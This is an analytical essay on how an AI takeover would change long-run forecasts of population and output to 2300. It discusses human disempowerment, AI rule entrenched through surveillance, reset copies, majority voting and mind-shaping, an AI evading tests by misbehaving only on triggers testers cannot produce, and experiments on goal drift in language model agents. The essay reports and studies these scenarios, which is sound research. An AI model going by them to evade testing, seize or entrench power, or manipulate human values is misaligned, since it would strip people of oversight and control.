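Even if nobody broke the law, people would probably own a shrinking part of the economy. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares them to Europe's landed aristocrats, who entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and political power and lost their dominance within one or two centuries. New fortunes came from factories and railways, and the landowners could not buy a stake in every new venture. Managers also knew far more about their businesses than distant investors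 did. If just 1 per cent of value went to newcomers in each round of investment, existing owners would hold 61 per cent after 50 rounds and 5 per cent after 300.

Commenters on that essay disagree about what happened to the aristocrats. One says the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Others reply that people notice the families that kept their money and forget the many that lost it, for example to revolution and land reform. Both sides could be right about humans under AI. If the economy grew by 5 per cent a year and people lost 1 per cent of their share each year, after 50 years they would be about seven times richer, but their share would be less than two-thirds of what it was at the start. In the essay's forecast, human lives become much richer during a transition of many decades or even centuries.

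The essay also predicts that human political power on Earth will outlast human economic power. After 50 years, elections might still settle local taxes and schools. After 300, they would presumably resemble votes in a wealthy retirement village where someone else owned the electricity, police and courts. Most work would be voluntary. Commenters on Kulveit's essay suggest that artists might still hire live models and that a taboo might keep AI out of positions of great authority, though the second suggestion assumes that people are still in charge.

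People could freely choose how many children to have. The table is based on the assumptions that generations are 30 years apart and death rates are like today's.

| Children per woman | Population after 300 years, starting from 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 30 million |
| 1.7 | 1 billion |
| 2.1 | 8 billion |
| 3.0 | 280 billion |

If pensioners preferred small families, their population could shrink almost to nothing without any violence. Large families would divide the same inheritance among more heirs. If AI medicine stopped ageing, both population and inheritance would follow a different course, because the people who owned everything at the start might still be alive and own it 300 years later.

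People would have so much free time that culture could flourish, and they could keep studying whatever they liked. But they would probably be like amateur astronomers today, who can enjoy a discovery without being able to build the telescope used to make it. After ten generations, perhaps few people could check whether the AI was telling the truth about their own investments.

### People priced out of land and energy

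A pensioner with no savings would do much worse. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) speculate in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that superhuman AI could bring about a "Malthusian destiny", a reference to Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until food runs short.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the pre-industrial economy that he had in mind as

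Y = A F(T, L)

Before industrialisation, output depended on labour, a fixed amount of land, and technology that hardly improved. People had children until another worker could produce only enough to stay alive. Landowners did well, and one more worker made no economic difference. Industrialisation reversed this by making labour scarce and land less important.

AI could make labour plentiful again. One can readily infer from the formula that if factories can produce machine workers, their number will rise until an additional machine earns barely enough to cover its electricity and repairs. People would have to compete with those machines for land and energy, while also needing food, water and a bearable temperature.

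Demand for solar power could price people out of farmland, as a rough calculation shows. A hectare of grain with an average yield feeds about 15 people, whose bodies together use about 1.5 kilowatts. In a place with average sunlight, solar panels covering half that hectare would supply about 200 kilowatts. If each kilowatt-hour were worth one US cent more than it cost to produce, the panels' owner could pay $17,500 a year in rent. To outbid the owner, each of the 15 people would have to pay nearly $1,200 a year for land alone, not counting seed or housing.

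Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways people could become destitute in a rich economy. AI systems could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppliers could stop making what people need because selling to machines is more profitable. Markets could also become too fast and complicated for people to take part in. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case of this, in which one region after another covers its farmland with solar panels. People protest, but machines outnumber them and kill violent protesters as pests. Most of the remaining humans die within a few years after the world abandons agriculture.

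*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) suggests that firms might keep people for work that needs little strength or intelligence, because human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while machines use metals that are becoming scarcer. There would also be billions of people available at the start. But although a human body uses little energy, feeding it takes much more, because crops waste most of the sunlight that falls on them. Solar panels on the land that feeds one person would supply about 13 kilowatts, probably far more than a robot would need to do that person's job.

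Ownership matters more than efficiency here. Someone who owned a farm could lease it to the machines and live very well on the rent, as long as somebody still sold food, but most people own no farmland. Korinek and Stiglitz find that, under plausible conditions, a government could tax the winners and compensate everyone who lost, even if machines came to dominate human labour. The government would need the power and the desire to do so, and *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that the desire would weaken once AI replaced labour.

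A simple rule reserving land for crops could be enough to prevent starvation. On a diet of grain, eight billion people need less than 4 per cent of the world's land. Reserving that land would cost about $9 trillion a year at the rent calculated above. That is about 8 per cent of world output today, but it would be a trivial share after a few decades of very fast growth. If people starved, it would therefore be because nobody with power wanted to prevent it.

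Without such a rule, the scenario above could be over long before the fiftieth year. A slower version, inferred from the same prices, is also possible. After 50 years, landowners and shareholders might be comfortable, while everyone else lived on charity and had few children because they could not afford to house them. Politics would be mostly about rent and rations. People who spent the day finding food would have little time for music or science, and schools might be among the first things they gave up. After 300 years, the owners' descendants might be the only humans left, and the size of the population would depend more on the price of land than on how many children people wanted.

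### Several AI powers in balance

Rival AIs might protect people better than a single ruler would. A commenter under *Prefer Law to Values* argues that Hanson's shared law could not survive one central power, but might survive among many AIs that kept each other in check. Assadi thinks that even an AI that wanted to turn the world into paperclips might earn money and buy paperclips if it could not win a war.

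AIs might not find it easy to unite against humans. Assadi notes that even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree, because they hide their strength or cannot guarantee that they will keep a promise. AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement, but one side could secretly add a weakness to it. This supports his claim that AIs would have trouble coordinating. But an alliance of AIs would only have to coordinate better than the humans it opposed, and his argument does not show that AIs would have more trouble than people.

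The number of powers might also be unstable because, as Kulveit points out, AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge. If two rivals merged, they could suddenly upset the balance. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that a balance could last for decades if the first AIs to match humans refused to build anything much more intelligent, because they could not be sure that it would respect their interests either. A commenter thinks this unlikely and expects them to speed up AI development instead.

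Competition between AIs could also endanger people. An AI ruler with no rivals can leave a forest or a city alone without risk to itself, but one that feared a neighbouring AI would want every power station it could get and might regard people in disputed territory as an obstacle.

None of these sources describes daily life under several AI powers, so the details here are inference. People might depend on different AIs for protection, much as small countries depend on larger ones. If the powers wanted residents, for legitimacy or for work they could not yet automate, they might compete for them by offering housing, money and political rights. A family could then improve its position by threatening to leave, but only while some power still had a use for people.

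After 50 years, birth rates could be high under an AI that subsidised children and close to zero under one that rationed housing. People might still vote, mainly on how to deal with the AI that protected them. After 300 years, separate schools and news could have produced peoples who barely understood each other, each with a different history of the takeover. Scientific knowledge would probably vary as much between territories, since an AI at war would be unlikely to teach the people it protected how its weapons worked. A projection would need separate figures for each territory, and a single war could make them useless.

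### Living well on a tiny share

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if AI development continues as it is, humanity will most likely survive without misery, but with only a tiny part of what it could have had. People could live as well as that part allowed. The argument depends on AIs caring at least slightly about human welfare. The paper compares this concern to that of people who would probably not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if they could save it safely and with very few resources.

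The essay also gives a reason why survivors might be treated well. Farm animals suffer because they are useful to us, as a side effect of producing meat or eggs cheaply. Conquered peoples often suffered for similar reasons. A mature superintelligence would have no use for human labour and so no motive to exploit it. This is a good answer to fears of slavery, but the first AIs to take power might still need people to run mines and factories, and could treat them badly while they did.

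Even a tiny share of the Sun's output could be very large by today's standards. If eight billion people received a thousandth of it, each would have about 48 terawatts, more than twice what the whole world uses now. If the population doubled every 50 years, each person would still have about three-quarters of a terawatt after 300 years.

The loss would be in what people could become, because the AIs would keep nearly all the galaxies within reach. A human mind could not get enough matter to grow as powerful as the strongest AIs, and in the very distant future people would run out of energy sooner. Almost none of this would appear in a projection to 2300. Population, health and income might all look better than in the baseline, even though humanity had permanently lost its say over nearly everything else.

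Commenters question how stable an arrangement would be in which AIs keep people alive but don't share power with them. AIs that valued people slightly less would let them die out, and AIs that valued them slightly more would share power. The commenters see no obvious reason why training would produce a level of concern between the two. However, the range of concern that leads to this outcome may be wider than they suggest, because keeping people alive would take far fewer resources than giving them a real share of power.

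Another commenter objects that people would not get to choose what kind of existence the AI preserved. The essay's definition of "the future of humanity" includes minds that descend from our civilisation even if none is biologically human. A defender of the argument accepts that a sufficiently stingy AI could let everyone now alive die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. Population would then fall to zero and rise again, perhaps centuries later, which would still be extinction for the people alive at the time.

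If the AI kept today's people alive, 50 years later they could be living long, healthy lives without compulsory work. Parents could have as many children as they liked. People might govern their own territory completely, with parliaments and courts. They could learn far more than anyone knows today, because the AI could explain its discoveries to them. These are inferences from the essay's claim that only limited resources need restrict the quality of human life.

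Three hundred years would give the AI much more time to change what people wanted. Kulveit compares humans dealing with far more capable AI to a five-year-old with her parents. The parents can change her wishes by force or trickery, but often they only have to point out a consequence or show her something new. She will probably take on their religion too. Kulveit suggests that laws might have to protect human minds from some kinds of influence, as they already protect children. Under AI rule, the AI would have to enforce those laws against itself. Later generations might sincerely say they were content and had no wish to govern, but if the AI had taught them what to want, this would be weak evidence that they were living well.

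## Whether AI rule could last for centuries

Few human governments have survived for 300 years without a conquest, a revolution or a fundamental change in what they stood for. If AI rule were equally fragile, a takeover in 2060 might be long over by 2300. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, give the most detailed argument that it could last much longer. They claim that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to keep a society devoted to the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The argument has three steps:

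1. AI would make it possible to store detailed goals without losing any information.
2. Institutions made up of AI systems could keep pursuing those goals competently.
3. If such an institution held most of the world's economic and military power, it could prevent anyone from disrupting it.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that this is feasible but not that it is likely, and only briefly discuss whether anyone would want it. They are confident in the steps of the argument about storage and disruption, but less certain that AI systems would stay faithful to their goals.

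### Why past regimes ended

Human regimes have ended or changed course for several reasons, and AI would not remove all of them.

| Cause | Example | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Death of rulers | Soviet and Chinese communism changed after their leaders died | Software does not age, and copies can survive an accident or assassination |
| Revolt | The Shah of Iran fell in 1979 after his army stood aside | Machines could replace soldiers and police who might refuse orders |
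| Invasion | The Aztec empire fell to the Spanish and their allies after about a century | A single world power would have no foreign enemies |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A dominant power could decide which inventions people may use |
| Changing values | Each generation replaces the last and thinks differently | AI systems need no new generations, though their goals might still change |

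The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues also mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Death may therefore matter less than it seems. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways first, so an immortal ruler would need protection from those too.

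Karnofsky argues in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* that societies also change because no ruler has ever been able to monitor and control most of what happens in a country, and because many governments want change, having promised to improve people's lives. AI surveillance could give a ruler far more control. Whether an AI ruler wanted to improve people's lives would depend on its goals.

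Karnofsky thinks that attack from outside is the cause technology is least likely to remove. A ruler with complete control at home could still lose a war.

### Storing a goal without loss

Writing preserves some of what people valued, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of gene editing. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an AI civilisation could store whole minds. It could start up a saved mind centuries later, describe a new dilemma and ask for a decision.

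A stored mind is a long string of digits, and hardware faults occasionally change one. If several computers hold the same string, they can compare copies and restore the digit that most of them have. Error-correcting codes can do the same in far less space than full copies. Calculations can be protected in a similar way, by running each part on several machines and passing on the most common answer. The hardware needed to keep the overall chance of error the same grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so going from a trillion operations to a million trillion would take about 50 per cent more.

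These methods assume that faults occur independently. An earthquake that destroys a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the copies have to be far apart. Once they are spread around the world, only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

### Keeping AI systems faithful to it

Perfect storage does not prevent goal drift, which is change over time in the goals an AI system or its successors pursue. A program can run without error and still learn something that changes its goals. An AI that kept its goals in a separate file could learn freely and still protect the file. But human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions that are hard to separate from the rest of people's thinking, and an AI's might too. Its concepts could also shift. An AI that had to protect "people" would have to decide whether the word included a computer copy of a person.

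Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could often reset its AI systems to an earlier state that it had tested thoroughly. For important decisions, it could run the original version and give that version only the information it needed. Systems that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more, and testers could examine the systems' internal calculations for signs of disloyalty.

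The institution could also let several copies decide separately and take a majority vote. If each of five copies is wrong with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms cover the cases where three, four or five copies are wrong, and the 10 is the number of ways to choose three copies out of five. If each copy errs 1 per cent of the time, the majority errs about once in 100,000 decisions. An institution that made 1,000 important decisions a year would make about one wrong decision per century.

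But copies of the same AI are likely to share weaknesses. Suppose a tenth of each copy's errors come from a flaw that misleads all five at once. The majority is then wrong about once in 1,000 decisions, or once a year, and adding more copies hardly helps. If the copies share all their errors, the vote is no better than asking one of them. Finnveden and colleagues would give each copy a different summary of the facts, which might expose errors caused by a misleading summary but not a flaw in the AI that was copied.

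Testing has a similar limit. An AI could plan to misbehave only when it sees something it can recognise but the testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number, so it would pass every test. Supervisors could step in whenever such an input appeared, or look for the plan inside the system, but nobody knows how readable advanced AI systems will be.

Experiments have already found goal drift over much shorter periods. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes tests in which agents had to pursue a goal over more than 100,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. All the agents tended to drift more when the task required them to adapt over a long time and their surroundings pushed them towards a different goal. They seemed to drift partly because they increasingly copied patterns from earlier in the text.

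In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer agents told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund mostly kept to this goal under pressure. But when they took over from weaker agents that had already drifted from it, they often adopted the drift. These agents received their goals as written instructions, so the results are only weak evidence of how firmly an AI would hold goals it had acquired in training. They do suggest a weakness in resetting an AI, since a fresh copy might pick up its predecessors' errors from the records they left.

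An institution that feared drift enough could stop its systems from exploring new philosophy, or even halt technological progress to avoid unfamiliar dilemmas. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could last millions of years on Earth because it could choose to stagnate in this way.

### Preventing disruption

A dominant institution could use AI to watch everyone. In 2022, renting eight advanced AI chips cost about $10 an hour, and together they could probably perform at least as many calculations as a human brain. At that price, having an AI watch each of eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times today's world output. But computing has historically become at least six times cheaper every decade. If that continued, the cost would fall to about $3 trillion a year after 30 years, which a rapidly growing AI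 economy could easily afford.

Less surveillance might be enough, because Finnveden and colleagues think the institution would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or escaping into space to start a rival civilisation. Their main doubt is about computer security, because one successful hack might do more damage if power is centralised than if many governments run separate systems.

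Natural disasters would be a minor threat to AI rule. A large asteroid or volcanic eruption endangers people mainly because dust blocks sunlight and crops fail, but AI systems could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The risk to AI would probably be lower.

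### How small the yearly risk has to be

The chance that AI rule lasts 300 years depends on its hazard rate, the chance per year that it ends, given that it has not ended yet. If that rate is a constant *h*, a 90 per cent chance of lasting 300 years requires

(1 − h)³⁰⁰ = 0.9

so *h* can be at most about 0.035 per cent a year, or one chance in 2,850.

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 300 years |
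|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 74% |
| 0.035% | 98% | 90% |

A regime with a 1 per cent chance of ending each year would last a century on average, about as long as the Aztec empire. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting three centuries, AI rule would need an annual risk of about 0.035 per cent, nearly 30 times lower. Ord's estimate for natural disasters is equivalent to only 0.0001 per cent a year, so almost all of that 0.035 per cent could come from drift, revolt, rival AIs and causes that nobody has thought of.

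The risk does not have to be this low at the start. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is very likely to survive for 10 years uses them to make itself secure for another 20, then uses those to prepare for the next 40, and so on. Five such periods last 310 years. If the government had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each one, it would have a 77 per cent chance of surviving all five. With a 98 per cent chance each time, it would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving all five.

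This makes long rule easier to achieve, but much of the danger to the AI's rule then comes in the early years. In its first decade, a misaligned AI might still depend on power stations and chip factories that people operate, and its opponents would remember how to run a country without it.

### Misaligned AI and its successors

Finnveden and colleagues assume that people have solved at least a simple version of the alignment problem, and they deliberately do not discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. Their argument therefore does not cover rule by a misaligned AI, the case that matters most here. Such an AI would have come to power because its developers failed to control its goals, and it would face the same difficulty with any new AI it built.

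*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes a paperclip-making AI that builds a more capable AI to collect steel. The new system soon starts taking apart the computers the old one runs on. Giving the new system the same goal might not help. If the first AI's goal is to maximise the number of paperclips it makes itself, a second AI with an exact copy of that goal would try to maximise its own production. It would then compete with the first for steel, and would probably win.

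The first AI could avoid this by giving both systems one shared goal instead of two matching ones. But Salib thinks AIs would mostly face the same alignment difficulties as people, including systems that develop dangerous intermediate aims as they learn. An AI that rewrote its own code would take the same risk. Salib notes in a forum reply that a version with different goals would have reason to keep them. To stop before its goals changed, the AI might need to understand its own workings well enough to predict the change.

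Salib concludes that AIs with roughly human abilities would probably prefer to stop improving until they had solved alignment. An AI in power could still run its existing program on faster computers, which should alter its goals less than training a new system would. Finnveden and colleagues argue that human-level AI would be enough for lock-in, so the AI may not need to become more intelligent to keep ruling.

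In some ways, the AI would have an easier task than its developers. It could copy itself exactly, question thousands of its copies and compare their answers. If it had no rivals, it could use slow, resource-intensive methods that a company racing its competitors would reject. It would have a motive to try, because keeping its present goals is one of the intermediate aims on Bostrom's list. Its successors' goals would only need to be similar enough to its own to be acceptable.

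A misaligned AI's goals might be hard to pass on. People who lock in a constitution can check later decisions against its text. A misaligned AI might have a jumble of tendencies left over from training, with no clear statement of what it wants, and its copies could disagree about how to apply them to a new situation. Asking the original version might settle such disagreements, but only if it had a definite answer.

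Rapid industrial growth would make it harder for AIs to keep their goals stable. An economy that doubled every three years would need huge numbers of AI systems to learn new jobs, and the goals of each one could drift. Finnveden and colleagues do not think technological progress alone is very likely to change an AI's goals, but they are most confident that goals would last in a civilisation that stagnates. An AI that wanted as many resources as possible would not choose to stagnate, so an AI with modest goals could more easily keep them for 300 years.

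### Rivals and distance

*MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Hanson's review of an earlier book by MacAskill, argues that immortality guarantees neither power nor stable values. Firms, cities and nations can in principle last for ever, but their values often change. Software does not age as people do, yet old programs stop working properly. Hanson also doubts that one AI would suddenly outgrow all the others. If many powers competed instead, evolution could favour the values that helped their holders win.

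Software is a better comparison for AI rule than firms or nations, which consist of people who die, quarrel and bring in new ideas. An AI institution could also bring back its founder to check a decision, which no company can do. Programs often fail because the systems around them change, so their owners have to keep updating them. An AI would likewise have to adapt to a changing world, and each adaptation could introduce drift. It could slow the changes around it only if it ruled without rivals.

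Finnveden and colleagues argue that competition might not favour particular goals. If every capable AI understood that it needed weapons and factories, an AI that wanted paperclips could fight as well as one that wanted gold monuments, so competition would reward skill rather than either goal. The argument is weaker for goals that use up resources during the competition. An AI that devoted half its output to people would grow more slowly than one that reinvested everything, so prolonged competition could remove the rulers that treated people best.

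Karnofsky suggests three ways competition might end. An AI that led by a few months during very rapid progress could gain a technological lead equivalent to several centuries. The major powers could divide up the galaxy and agree not to attack each other. Or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. He does not claim that any of these will happen, and says he is "far from confident" in his reasoning about lock-in. The close race between AI companies in 2026 makes a decisive early lead less likely.

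Even if competition continued, its results might be predictable. Karnofsky imagines a galaxy full of digital beings that do little except work and gather resources, because they outcompeted those that did anything else. This outcome could be as hard to reverse as one that a ruler had chosen.

Distance would also make it harder to keep an AI's goals stable. A colony 100 light years away that asked for advice would wait 200 years for a reply, and its goals might drift in the meantime. Finnveden and colleagues answer that each expedition could carry a protected copy of the original goals and a procedure for settling disputes when colonies met again. This would work only if the AI had already prevented drift within each colony. Distance would hardly matter before 2300, since nearly all of the AI's industry would probably still be in the solar system, where messages between the Sun and the outer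 planets take hours at most.

### Lasting rule without a lasting goal

MacAskill's 2025 essay is about persistent path dependence, in which an event that could easily have gone differently has predictable and very long-lasting effects on the value of the future. These effects can last even if society keeps changing. If China rather than the United States became the dominant power after superintelligence arrived, its government might change greatly over the centuries, but the future could still differ from one in which the United States had become dominant.

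According to MacAskill, past upheaval is poor evidence that the future will stay open to change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Several of his reasons match those of Finnveden and colleagues, including AI-run institutions, immortality and the end of major inventions. He adds that rulers could design their subjects' minds to approve of the government, which would leave little need for surveillance.

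MacAskill estimates that the variance in how valuable the future might be will shrink by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possibilities are spread, and a fall of a third would reduce the standard deviation, another measure of spread, by only about 18 per cent. He expects most of the reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. The estimate is a personal judgement, and he is not confident that the events he describes will happen.

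He also thinks that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation. That civilisation could change its goals, split into rival powers or replace its rulers without returning power to people. Imperial China is a rough parallel, since emperors ruled for about two thousand years although few dynasties lasted 300.

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI in charge has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing power to another AI or drifting to a different goal. The original goal then has about a 5 per cent chance of lasting 300 years. If one in 50 of these changes puts people back in charge, AI rule as a whole has a 0.02 per cent chance of ending each year, and about a 94 per cent chance of lasting 300 years.

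The figure of one in 50 is a guess, and it could be much too low soon after a takeover, when people still had the skills to run an economy. An AI might also drift towards valuing human freedom and give power back, or a war between AIs might wreck the machines that kept them in control. But after several generations, the fall of one AI would let people regain power only if humans had survived, knew how to run the economy without AI and could prevent any other AI from taking over.

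For these reasons AI rule may last even if no particular goal does. People who survived the takeover might still be in danger later, because each new ruler might treat them differently. A hazard rate of 1 per cent a year would mean about three changes of goal or ruler in 300 years. If each change carried a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, the total risk from three changes would be about 27 per cent, on top of the risk from the takeover itself.

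## Recalculating the projection with the wild card in it

A forecast that allows for an AI takeover has to combine worlds where a takeover happens with worlds where it doesn't. The standard way to do this is a mixture, an average of the two forecasts weighted by probability:

forecast = (1 − *p*) × forecast without takeover + *p* × forecast with takeover

Here *p* is the chance that a takeover has happened by a given year, so a full projection needs one value of *p* for 2050, another for 2100 and so on. Rennert and colleagues did the same kind of averaging when they combined their economists' answers.

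The formula works for probabilities, such as the chance that fewer than a billion people are alive, but not for medians. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the world is empty and a 40 per cent chance that its population follows a projection with a median of 7.5 billion. The weighted average of the two medians is 3 billion, but the true median is zero, because the chance that no one is alive is more than 50 per cent.

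### Population in 2300

The baseline projection for 2300 has a median of 7.5 billion people and a 5th percentile of 2.8 billion. Suppose that the chance of a takeover is 10 per cent and that a quarter of takeovers lead to extinction, as Greenblatt guesses. Then 2.5 per cent of futures have no people. To isolate the effect of extinction, suppose also that population in the other futures follows the baseline distribution. The probabilities here and in the later examples are illustrative.

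Half of all futures must lie below the new median. Empty worlds make up 2.5 percentage points of that half, so the other 47.5 must come from the 97.5 per cent of futures that still have people:

47.5 / 97.5 = 48.7 per cent

The new median is therefore the 48.7th percentile of the baseline. Interpolating between the published percentiles gives 7.4 billion, barely below the baseline median of 7.5 billion. The same method lowers the 5th percentile from 2.8 billion to about 2.2 billion, near the bottom of the likely range of 2 to 26 billion that *Between 2 and 26 billion?* (Nater, 2023) reports for the same population model.

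| Chance of takeover | Extinction if takeover happens | Futures with no people | Median | 5th percentile | Chance of under 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0% | 7.5 billion | 2.8 billion | 5% |
| 10% | 25% | 2.5% | 7.4 billion | 2.2 billion | 7% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 7.2 billion | 0 | 10% |
| 20% | 75% | 15% | 6.6 billion | 0 | 19% |
| 100% | 25% | 25% | 5.8 billion | 0 | 29% |

The median would still be 5.8 billion even if a takeover were certain. A median depends only on how many futures lie on each side of it, so it wouldn't change if a future with five billion people had no people instead.

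The 5th percentile has the opposite problem of being too sensitive to the chance of a takeover. If that chance is 19 per cent, 4.75 per cent of futures are empty and the 5th percentile is above zero, but at 20 per cent, 5 per cent of futures are empty and it falls to zero. Nobody can estimate the chance of a takeover to within one percentage point, so a planner should not rely on a figure that can change this much.

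The projection also depends on how many people are assumed to survive a takeover. Suppose a quarter of takeovers cause extinction and another quarter leave only a few thousand people in a reserve. If the chance of a takeover is 10 per cent, then 5 per cent of futures have at most a few thousand people, and the 5th percentile falls to that level.

Anyone could do a fuller version of this calculation with the 10,000 simulated futures that Rennert and colleagues published. This would mean picking 1,000 at random, giving each a takeover date and setting the population to zero in 250 of them. The other 750 would need new population and output figures for life under AI rule. Changing both together would restore the link between them that the original projections omit.

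### Output

Output is harder to average because its possible values are so far apart. The table mixes two cases. At 2 per cent growth a year, an economy is about 7 times larger after a century. At 25 per cent, a rate within the range that Growiec and Prettner expect under full automation, it is about 5 billion times larger.

| Chance of 25% growth for a century | Average output (today = 1) | Median output |
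|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| One in a billion | 12 | 7 |
| One in a million | 4,900 | 7 |
| 1% | 49 million | 7 |
| 10% | 490 million | 7 |

A one-in-a-billion chance is enough to raise the average from 7 to 12. A one-in-a-million chance makes the average about 400 times larger than that, and nobody can distinguish between the two chances in this subject.

Physical limits do not solve the problem. Waste heat would stop this kind of growth on Earth after about 40 years, unless each unit of output needed less and less energy. If output then stayed constant at about 7,500 times its starting level, the average after a century, with a 10 per cent chance of fast growth, would be about 760 times today's output instead of 490 million times. That average would still be a hundred times the median, and it would depend almost entirely on when the fast growth stopped.

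Averaging growth rates describes a future that nobody expects, although it looks safer. If there is a 90 per cent chance of 2 per cent annual growth and a 10 per cent chance of 25 per cent, output will multiply over a century by either 7 or 5 billion. The average rate, 4.3 per cent a year, would multiply it by 67.

Output per head is also infinite in a future with working factories and no people. Including even one such future makes the average infinite. Even where people survive, output is no longer a good measure of their income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a future in which growth accelerates but the AI captures an increasing share of it. A projection that includes takeovers should therefore report total output and human income separately.

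Average population is still a useful summary after this recalculation, because population cannot reach billions of times its present size by 2300. In the first example the average falls by exactly 2.5 per cent, although this small fall does not show that some worlds are empty. The chance of crossing a threshold, such as fewer than a billion people or output above 100 times today's, is more informative and does not depend on how extreme the extreme cases are. Medians and percentiles are useful within each kind of world. Average output and average output per head are not useful once fast growth has an appreciable probability.

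### A single transition or a yearly hazard

So far *p* has been a single number for 2300, but its value in any other year depends on how the risk builds up over time. A recurring danger adds to the total every year, while a danger confined to a single transition adds to it only once. The table compares a one-off risk of 10 per cent early in the period with a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year.

| Years from now | Chance of avoiding a one-off 10% risk | Chance of avoiding a 0.1% yearly risk |
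|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 95% |
| 105 | 90% | 90% |
| 275 | 90% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 37% |

For a plan that ends in 2075, the one-off risk is larger than the yearly hazard, but by 2300 the yearly hazard has done more than twice as much damage.

The 0.1 per cent figure comes from the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, which used it as the yearly chance of extinction. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that at this rate humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. It considers this far too pessimistic, partly because a constant rate treats every danger as one that recurs for ever. Artificial superintelligence might kill everyone when it first appears, but if people survived that transition, the danger might not persist. It might also turn out that nobody can build such a system,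 in which case the apparent risk came only from not knowing whether it was possible.

Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure of 0.1 per cent a year is at least ten times too high. If 0.1 and 0.01 per cent are equally likely to be right, the chance of surviving 275 years is the average of 76 and 97 per cent, or about 87 per cent. Over 10,000 years it is about 18 per cent, thousands of times higher than Stern's rate implies. Over such long periods, nearly all of the chance of survival comes from the possibility that the lower rate is correct.

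AI does not fit neatly into either column of the table. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes *step hazard*, the danger of training a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows, from *state hazard*, the danger of keeping a system of a given capability in use. A pause in development removes step hazard while it lasts, but existing systems still have opportunities to act against their developers. If people kept using systems that might take over, the risk would keep accumulating during the pause.

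The gradual route also has no single moment of danger. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts decisive catastrophes with accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. This distinction makes little difference to a projection to 2300, provided that the danger ends before then. A total risk of 10 per cent, spread evenly over 50 years, is about 0.21 per cent a year, and after those 50 years the result is the same as for a one-off risk of 10 per cent. The difference is large only for forecasts of the years when the threshold might be crossed.

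### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations might pass through a "time of perils", in which they can destroy themselves but have not yet learned to prevent it. What philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis is that humanity is in such a period now, and that the risk of extinction will become low if we get through it.

The philosopher David Thorstad examines this hypothesis in *High risk, low reward*. He starts with a simple model in which the chance of extinction, *r*, is the same in every century. Humanity then survives for an average of (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries, which is 999 if *r* is 0.1 per cent and four if it is 20 per cent. People who believe that the risk this century is very high therefore cannot expect a long future unless they have a reason to think that the risk will fall.

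Suppose that the risk is 20 per cent a century for *N* centuries and 0.1 per cent afterwards. The chance of getting through the dangerous period is 0.8^*N*, and the expected length of the future is

0.8^*N* × 999 + (1 − 0.8^*N*) × 4

This is another mixture, but of a safe world and a permanently dangerous one instead of a world without a takeover and a world with one. The result is 641 centuries if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 111 if it lasts ten, and back to about four if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares this to someone facing a 20 per cent chance of dying each day, who has a 64 per cent chance of surviving a weekend but practically no chance of surviving a year.

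A projection to 2300 covers less than three centuries, so the differences are smaller but still large. With a constant risk of 20 per cent a century, humanity has a 54 per cent chance of surviving until then. If the risk falls to 0.1 per cent a century in 2100, the chance is 84 per cent.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by uniting more closely. But several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so he argues that uniting the world would make reducing the risk at most twenty times more important to their governments. He thinks the hypothesis needs a much larger change.

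*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a stronger, economic argument that safety is a luxury. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they give up a larger share of consumption to reduce danger. The hazard rate can then rise at first and later fall towards zero. The paper calls this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists have proposed for pollution.

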